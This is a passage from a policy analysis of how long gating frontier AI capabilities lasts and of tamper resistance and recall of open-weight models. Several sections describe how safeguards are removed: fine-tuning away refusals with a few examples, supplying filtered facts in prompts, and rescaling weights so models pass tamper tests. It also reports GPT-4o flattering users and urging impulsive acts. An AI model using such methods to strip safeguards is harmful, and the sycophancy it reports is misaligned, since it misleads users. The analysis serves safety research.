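| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 months |
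| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates all fall between three and eight months, but they differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's overall gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, while in Epoch's most recent figures the open models are further behind in cyber.

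Results for a single model vary almost as much. DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to Uren. AISI found V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind on a simulated network. CAISI found it eight months behind overall. In the same month as CAISI's test, Michigan Public (2026) cited a report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed".

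None of these measurements gives a lag for biology. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous biology questions, not how well it could answer them, and AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities. This gap is serious because biology is one of the two fields that developers restrict most.

### Why the lag can mislead

The lag between open and closed models measures how long ago a closed model reached the level an open model has just matched. It doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

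Chauvin and colleagues put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. If closed models in general took seven months to reach its level, and open models still trailed them by four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027.

That estimate may be too slow. In Epoch's October result, GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of mid-April 2026 at the latest, and probably of a little earlier. That is close to the date of Mythos Preview. Chinese developers also improve quickly on particular tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long cyberattacks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

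An average score can also hide how much damage a model can do. A model that completes 17 steps of a 32-step attack has done less than half the damage, because the later steps are harder and the data theft comes at the end. But 17 steps may be all a criminal needs against a dentist's office. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so the scores overstate what every model could do against a defended network. Its testers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models slightly. If distilled models do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, as TechRepublic suggests, the real gap is wider than measured.

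All of these figures measure the lag from public releases. Glasswing's members had Mythos two months before the public had Fable, and developers use their new models before anyone else does. The gap between the best existing model and the best one the public can download is therefore longer than the published lag.

### A hundred-dollar task two years later

Even after an equal model is available to everyone, the cost of running it limits who can misuse it and how often. That limit disappears quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A task that costs $100 at first would then cost 100 / 13ᵗ dollars after *t* years:

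| Time since release | Cost of the same task |
|---|---|
| At release | $100 |
| 4 months | $43 |
| 7 months | $22 |
| 1 year | $7.70 |
| 2 years | $0.59 |

An attack that takes 10,000 such tasks would cost $1 million at release, which only a government or a rich criminal group would spend. Two years later it would cost about $5,900.

These are the costs of using a model. Someone must first pay to train it, and Epoch's estimate doesn't describe how fast training costs are falling. But an attacker who waits for an open-weight model avoids those costs, because the company that publishes the weights has already paid them.

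Open models are often cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but on the tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

The equipment gets cheaper as well. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models' performance within a year or less. A user then no longer needs to rent a server, so no cloud company can notice what the model is doing.

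### Months instead of decades

By these measurements, a gate on an ordinary advance in AI limits access for roughly four to eight months before people can download something as good. For a jump as large as Mythos, it may do so for about a year. The period is shorter if another company sells a similar hosted model with weaker safeguards, which can happen within weeks.

Drug makers have much longer than AI developers before competitors can sell a copy. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and although the company has to publish its recipe, it can sue competitors who use it. The FDA approved a generic version of thalidomide 25 years after it first approved the drug. AI developers have no comparable exclusive right to a capability. Their terms of use forbid distillation, but they can do little against a company in another country that ignores those terms. Just Security's *From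 Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would create a public list of such companies and allow sanctions against them. The bill would not cover independent research, and even a patent would not stop a criminal.

Drugs that are hard to make are a closer comparison to leading AI models. Fentanyl was invented around 1960, but illegal producers did not sell it widely in the United States until the 2010s. Such a barrier lasts partly because every new producer needs a laboratory, ingredients and a competent chemist. Training a leading AI model is at least as difficult, but once one company has done it and published the weights, everyone else can use the model without training their own.

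### Whether a few months are enough

In June 2026 Uren argued in a newsletter, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the lead over open-weight models was already too short to be worth debating. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that nobody could now keep these abilities from malicious users, and agreed. But Kimi K3, the strongest open model that AISI and CAISI had tested by the end of July, was still well behind the leading American models, so the lead, though short, had not disappeared.

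The number of publicly reported flaws rose sharply during Glasswing, but Chauvin and colleagues caution that spending on the search rose at the same time, so they can't tell how much of the increase was due to Mythos. Glasswing's members might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on an older model. Repairing a flaw protects the software's users however it was found. But if the extra spending explains most of the increase, the case for restricting Mythos is weaker, because defenders could have done the same work without a head start.

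After a flaw is reported, somebody still has to write the fix, put it into an update and get the update onto people's machines. Until then, the fix can help attackers. Epoch tested this in October with Firefox, a web browser whose fixes anyone can read before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

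A long list of repairs is also a guide to attacking machines that don't have them yet. The lead time therefore has to be long enough for installing the repairs as well as finding the flaws, and installation times vary widely. A browser updates itself within days or weeks. An office may test an update for months before installing it, and a hospital may keep a scanner running for ten years on software that its maker no longer maintains.

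Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose defenders find all the flaws on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines are repaired in each period shown in the first column. The other columns give the share still vulnerable when attackers get an equally capable model.

| Time to repair half the machines | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
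| 2 weeks (browsers) | under 1% | nearly none | nearly none |
| 3 months (office software) | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 years (hospital equipment) | 89% | 82% | 71% |

Four months of lead time is plenty for browsers. For office software, each extra month helps a lot, and holding the gate for seven months instead of four halves the number of exposed machines. Almost no realistic lead is long enough for old hospital equipment, and its owners would do better to disconnect it from the internet. A few months therefore matter for a large part of the world's software, including most of what ordinary people use, but make little difference for software that nobody updates.

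It is also close to right for biology. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if everything went well. He presents this as a concern that testing should settle, and nobody has measured how long the lead would be. But if it resembles the lead in cyber, a restriction that lasted only six months would leave defenders with most of their work still to do. The delay would still be worth having, because fewer people could make the attempt during those six months.

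## Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, the only safeguards left are the ones built into the weights. If a downloaded model won't help with a weapon, either its developer trained it to refuse or it never learned the relevant facts.

Someone who holds a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards in private for as long as they like, whereas a thalidomide patient has no access to most of the controls on the drug. **Tamper resistance** is how much work it takes to remove a safeguard with access to the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much further training the safeguard survives.

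### How a few examples undo a refusal

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it, much more briefly, to answer questions helpfully and refuse some of them. This later training changes whether the model answers a question about viruses, for example, but leaves most of its knowledge of viruses in place.

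*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that refusal training often mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If refusal training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's opening words from 50% to 0.001%, the whole answer becomes 50,000 times rarer, even if the probabilities of all the later words stay the same. Further training that makes the opening likely again then brings back the rest of the answer. The paper also reports that a model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when the researchers only made it more likely to open with a refusal.

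*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on between 10 and 100 harmful examples removed most of the refusals from both Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model from OpenAI. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train refusals. The researchers tested the models with 330 harmful requests. The altered models also complied with kinds of request that the examples had not covered.

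OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private but let customers upload examples, then trained a private copy of the model on them. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove the model's refusals, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Screening the uploads would not have solved the problem, because another set of ten examples with nothing explicitly harmful in it also worked. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore gives customers a way to train away a model's refusals, as they could if they held the weights. But the altered copy still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter its answers and close the customer's account.

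Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. Training on new material may undo some of the model's earlier training to refuse, or training it to be more helpful may work against that training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes could make it less safe without noticing.

These models are several generations old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove them, and worry mainly about the few who are highly motivated.

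*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

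Many people who remove refusals from a model mean no harm. Refusals get in the way of novelists and security researchers. The American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. But a model retrained to refuse nothing will help anyone who downloads it, even if the person who retrained it meant no harm.

Removing safeguards is harder on the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models and so has a stake in the question.

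Models' tamper resistance is difficult to compare because studies have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to the capabilities it already has. A model that has little knowledge of viruses will give poor advice about them even without refusals. To make that model dangerous, the attacker also needs to add the missing knowledge, which takes specialist data and much more training.

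OpenAI tested for both problems before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately training the larger model for misuse. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

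The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It soon refused almost nothing, but its scores on general science questions held up, so removing the refusals caused little or no loss of ability.

Wallace and colleagues next tried to improve the model's biology skills by training it on specialist data and having it practise searching the web. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the researchers' estimate of an expert's score. But the retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser.

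The original model never refused requests in the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it could not complete any attack on a simulated network. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too soon, and the brief hacking training did not fix these general weaknesses.

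Repeated attempts helped the model more than training did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would solve 75% of professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker who searches a copy of some software for flaws can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, but hundreds of failed attacks on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI compared the retrained version of gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained version was on the whole no better than o3, and only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

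This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, since refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. A stronger attack could still do more, because the researchers had fairly small sets of specialist data, gave the model simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had cut from its pretraining data. OpenAI also ran the study on its own product. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

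The gpt-oss result is also weak evidence about later models. General weaknesses limited its hacking ability, and newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have fewer of them. As open models become more capable, attackers have less to teach them and may only need to remove their refusals.

Comparing each release with the models already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each beat the last by three points on a test of dangerous skills, no single increase looks large, but together they add 30 points. Wallace et al. and Bengio et al. both warn about this. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit on how dangerous a model may be, as well as a comparison with existing models.

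### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so keeping the model from acquiring that knowledge might be a more durable safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then read the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about one in twelve.

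They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but fairly harmless. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options side by side, and the filtered models then did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

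The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning. The researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Even then, the filtered models remained much less knowledgeable than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

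The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, so the number of steps is not a large obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money. They think finding good data would be harder. The public questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

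For some models, the data left out as a safeguard is easy to find. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on 110 such viruses. The altered model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Scientists publish viral genomes because vaccine makers and public health laboratories need them, so leaving them out of a model does little to keep them from an attacker.

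### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned.

Another technique, called circuit breaking, did prevent this. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing of dangerous subjects becomes scrambled, which stops it from using an abstract even when the answer is right there. But circuit breaking didn't survive fine-tuning, even on harmless text from Wikipedia. The researchers therefore tried combining it with filtering:

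| Defence | Hostile fine-tuning | Facts in the prompt | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

An attacker who knows about both defences would presumably use both attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if someone can find the dangerous text with a search engine, the model adds little by reading it for them. This is reassuring when a single paper contains the answer, but less so when the attacker needs help understanding dozens of papers or working out why an experiment failed.

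### Why filtering suits some subjects better than others

The results of filtering training data depend on how thoroughly the developer does it. OpenAI cut several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, which evidently left enough for the model to learn from. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference between its biology scores and those of o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way.

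Even a thorough filter misses some documents, and this may become a bigger problem as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of mislabelled text could teach them something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and weak even for their size, so it is hard to know how well their results would apply to a leading model.

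A stricter filter on training data catches more dangerous material but also removes more harmless science. A model that never learned virology is as unhelpful to a verified virologist as to a stranger. The virologist could put the missing papers in the prompt, but an attacker could do the same.

Filtering training data seems to work best on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. It works poorly on general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Casper and colleagues count hacking among the unresolved cases, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without any examples of software flaws would also be poor at programming. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for cybersecurity.

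### The rescaling test of October 2026

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge protects even a biology model. Certifying tamper resistance means guaranteeing, before release, that an attacker would have to train the model by at least a certain amount. The researchers argue that the absence of dangerous information cannot guarantee this, because it does not determine how fast the model can learn.

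They prove this with a tiny model. Its input is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same as the input. The model multiplies the input by a single weight, *a*, which starts at 0. It therefore always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about the correct ones. The usual measure of its error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct.

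Their experiment used O'Brien and colleagues' own models and relied on the fact that a neural network's weights can be changed in some ways without affecting its outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* × *b*. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input. Changing them to *a* = 4 and *b* = ¼ leaves every output the same, because the product is still 1. Researchers call such a change a **reparameterisation**.

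But the two versions learn at different speeds. A training step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. The effect of changing *a* is proportional to *b*, and vice versa, so a small step changes the output in proportion to *a*² + *b*². That sum is 2 for the original weights and about 16 for the rescaled ones, so the same attack changes the rescaled model about eight times as fast. Undoing the rescaling restores the original speed.

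Rosati and colleagues rescaled matching sets of weights throughout the filtered and unfiltered models. This took one pass through the file and no training or data. They then fine-tuned each version on the bioweapons questions for 293 steps, and repeated each run three times:

| Model | Score on questions used in training | Score on new questions | Steps before it first reached 60% in training (median) |
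|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in training. It also made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one accounts for rescaling.

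The scores on new questions don't fully support that conclusion. These questions better test whether a model has learned the subject rather than memorised answers, and on them the rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap. With only three runs of each kind, the remaining six points could be chance, but they could also be a real benefit of filtering. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues limit their finding to these runs and accept that filtering can still be useful.

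Their result matters most for how developers and regulators test safeguards. The slowed-down model would pass a standard test of tamper resistance, although nobody had removed anything from it and an attacker could reverse the change in one pass. A tester therefore has to try the fastest version of the model that an attacker could easily make. Even then, a failed attack is evidence only about the methods the tester tried, as with the searches for jailbreaks of hosted models.

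### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a developer that wanted to give virologists a fuller version would have to train a second model, at enormous cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) to get both versions from one training run. The research firm AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

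It works like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The developer then lets the module learn from the text, while keeping the general weights frozen for some or all of these updates.
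3. When it trains on ordinary text, the general weights learn as usual. The developer sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the model works well with or without it.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of the knowledge of virology goes with it.

The researchers used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each subject's module can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed about the same. The resulting gap in knowledge also withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well as one made by filtering the training data. By contrast, after an "unlearning" method was applied to a finished model, a little fine-tuning brought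 back most of the knowledge.

GRAM may also handle the mislabelled text that worried Shilov and colleagues better than filtering does. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, a filter let the unlabelled virology texts through and the whole model learned from them. GRAM trained on the unlabelled texts with every module switched on, but much of the virology knowledge still ended up in the virology module, and deleting that module removed more of it than filtering had. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real filter tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual or badly translated documents.

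A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its virology module and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted researchers. This would be closer to pharmacy-style gating than anything else in open-weight AI, because the public would get the ordinary product and approved users the restricted one. Downloaders could not switch the module back on, because their file would not contain it. But they could still try to teach the model virology or supply papers in the prompt, and Rosati and colleagues' argument about filtered data applies equally to a deleted module. Anyone who stole the complete version would also get the virology module.

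The method is also a long way from use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Deletion removed a larger share of what larger models would otherwise have learned about the subject, but still left them with more knowledge of it than smaller models. Some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate.

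### Pills that resist crushing

The closest pharmaceutical equivalent to these safeguards is the abuse-deterrent pill, such as an opioid tablet made harder to crush and inject. In 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a widely abused opioid, began selling a version that also turns to gel in water. As with a tamper-resistant model, the control is built into the product, and the buyer can try to defeat it at home.

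An abuse-deterrent pill makes abuse harder but not impossible. It also blocks only certain methods, since someone can still swallow too many tablets whole. Filtering a model's training data has a similar weakness if the model resists fine-tuning but can still use the missing facts when a prompt contains them.

Removing a model's safeguards resembles defeating a tablet's only until someone succeeds. A person who defeats one tablet gets one dose. They can share the method, but everyone else still has to obtain tablets and repeat the work. A person who removes a model's safeguards can upload the altered model for others to use without repeating the work. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can reach many users in this way. If a group spent $1 million altering a model and 10,000 people downloaded it, the work would have cost $100 per user.

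Tamper resistance therefore has to hold against the most capable person who is willing to share an altered model, whereas a tamper-resistant pill is mostly effective if it stops most buyers from tampering with it. Hobbyists and companies already publish models without refusals. Safeguards that force attackers to add an ability could limit the spread better than refusals do, because a group that had spent a lot of money teaching a model to design weapons might prefer to keep it secret. Anyone who did get a copy would still need computers powerful enough to run it, but would not need to know how to remove a safeguard.

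## What can and cannot be recalled after release

When a medicine turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can ask for it back. In the United States a company can start a recall itself or act on a request from the FDA. According to the FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry*, the agency oversees the company's plan and takes further action if the recall isn't working. A recall goes roughly like this:

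1. The company works out which batches are faulty. Packets carry lot numbers, so it rarely has to withdraw everything it has sold. CHPW's *Drug Recall Report*, a list from an American health insurer, gives at least ten lot numbers for a testosterone product that Strides Pharmacy recalled in April 2025 because it contained benzene, which can cause cancer.
2. The company notifies the buyers. The FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder* explains that the least serious recalls may stop at wholesalers and the next class at pharmacies. The most serious go on to patients.
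3. Buyers return the stock or destroy it, and the company checks that they received its letter and acted on it.
4. The company reports to the FDA how many customers it notified and how they responded. According to the trade publication Healthcare Packaging, it can close the recall once it has recovered all the product it can.

The FDA judges a recall by the company's efforts to notify customers and remove the product. Letters and replies are easier to count than capsules, but they don't show what share of the drug came back, so it is hard to say how complete a typical recall is.

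Recalls can also be slow. MedShadow, a site that covers the risks of medicines, reports that Glenmark Pharmaceuticals recalled nearly 47 million potassium chloride capsules in 2024 because they did not dissolve properly, a flaw that can kill. Glenmark told wholesalers in May and the public in June. One woman's family learned of the recall weeks after she had taken the capsules and died.

A drug recall can miss some of the stock and still end the danger, because the remaining stock gets used up or expires. Thalidomide should be easier to recall than most drugs because it has a register and a limit on each supply.

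For an AI developer, the task depends on who has the model:

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights | Distilled ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The developer and its cloud partners | Anyone who has downloaded it | The thief and anyone the thief supplies | The rival that trained on the answers, and its users |
| Whom the developer can notify | Nobody else needs to act | The public, but few holders by name | Nobody, unless it identifies the thief | The rival, if it can identify it |
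| What the developer can withdraw | The whole service | The official copy | Nothing | Future answers |
| What remains | Answers already given | All other copies | All stolen copies | The rival's model |

### Two hosted models withdrawn within hours

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

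Anthropic was faster in June 2026, when the US government's order led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune about seven hours after the order arrived that the company had already disabled both models. The order named only those two, and Anthropic left its other models running.

A hosted model can also return with changes, as Fable did with its new filter, whereas a drug company that corrects a fault has to make new capsules and ship them to every pharmacy.

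Both companies acted quickly once they had decided to, but deciding can take longer. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A developer that stops serving a model but keeps the weights also still has to protect them from theft.

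### Taking down a published model

The developer of an open-weight model can at least remove it from the official page. In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and took it down within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic answers. People who had already downloaded the weights soon put copies back on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as the licence allowed.

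Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-directional, since a developer can publish a closed model later but can't undo the release. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and someone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old version. A developer that decides after publication that its model is too dangerous has to rely on measures taken by others, such as hosting sites refusing to carry it.

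The alternative is to delay publishing the weights, the step that can't be reversed. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, it could still have decided not to.

### One surviving copy among a thousand

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people who hold a model's weights to delete the file, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average, ten copies survive, and any one of them is enough to supply everyone again, since copying the file costs almost nothing. If every holder gave a copy to one new person a day, a single copy would become 1,024 copies in ten days.

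Suppose 1,000 thalidomide patients, each with a month's supply, return 99% of their capsules. The remaining 1% would supply ten patients for a month. Those capsules could still do terrible harm if a pregnant woman took one, but they would be gone after that month.

The next table repeats both calculations for more reliable holders.

| Share deleted or returned | Copies expected to remain | Chance that at least one copy remains | Capsules that remain |
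|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% | A month's supply for ten patients |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% | A month's supply for one patient |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% | About three days' supply for one patient |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% | Less than one day's supply |

Recalling 99% of a drug's stock removes nearly all of the danger, but recalling 99% of a model's copies removes almost none of it, because the remaining copies can be duplicated. For a model recall to have a 99% chance of working, each holder's chance of failing to comply must be only 1 in 100,000.

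A recall is more likely to succeed when there are fewer holders. If Anthropic had sent the weights of Mythos Preview to about 50 Glasswing members and later asked for them back, and each member had been 99% likely to delete every copy, the chance of a copy surviving would have been 39%. That is well below near-certainty, but still high for a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. Anthropic hosted the model instead, so it could end the members' access without asking them to delete anything.

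Unlike the holders in the calculation, real holders don't decide independently. If they all follow the same law or the same company's instructions, they may delete their copies together, which makes a complete recall more likely. But the people who want a model for an attack are the least likely to give it up, and a popular model has far more than 1,000 holders. A complete recall would also require deleting the altered versions that people have made and shared.

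### Copies without a list of holders

The developer of an open-weight model can publicly ask users to delete it, and many would. But if a model's weights are stolen, the developer may not know who has them or even that the theft happened, and the thief has no reason to delete them on request.

Distillation leaves even less to recall, because the rival never had the original weights. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5, the June suspension would have kept Moonshot from collecting more answers for over two weeks, but Anthropic could not recall any that Moonshot had already saved. Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights. Even if a court made Moonshot delete the model now, everyone who had downloaded those weights would still have them.

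Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a modified copy back to the model it came from. These methods, like the marks that developers can hide in weights, may identify a stolen model that appears in public, but they don't retrieve it. They are of little use against distillation because the student model has its own weights.

### Removing Chinese models from American companies

American politicians have also begun to worry about Chinese open-weight models inside American products. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives, published the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They looked in particular at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

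The House committee chairs warn that if Chinese open-weight models become widely used, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They compare the models to network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

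The text from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a shorter estimate for AI models, which "can take months of work" to replace. That seems plausible for one known product, since a company has to choose another model, adapt it and test everything that depends on it. Finding the models may take longer. An inspector can see a Huawei radio on a mast, but somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. If thousands of companies first have to discover which models they are running, replacement could well take years.

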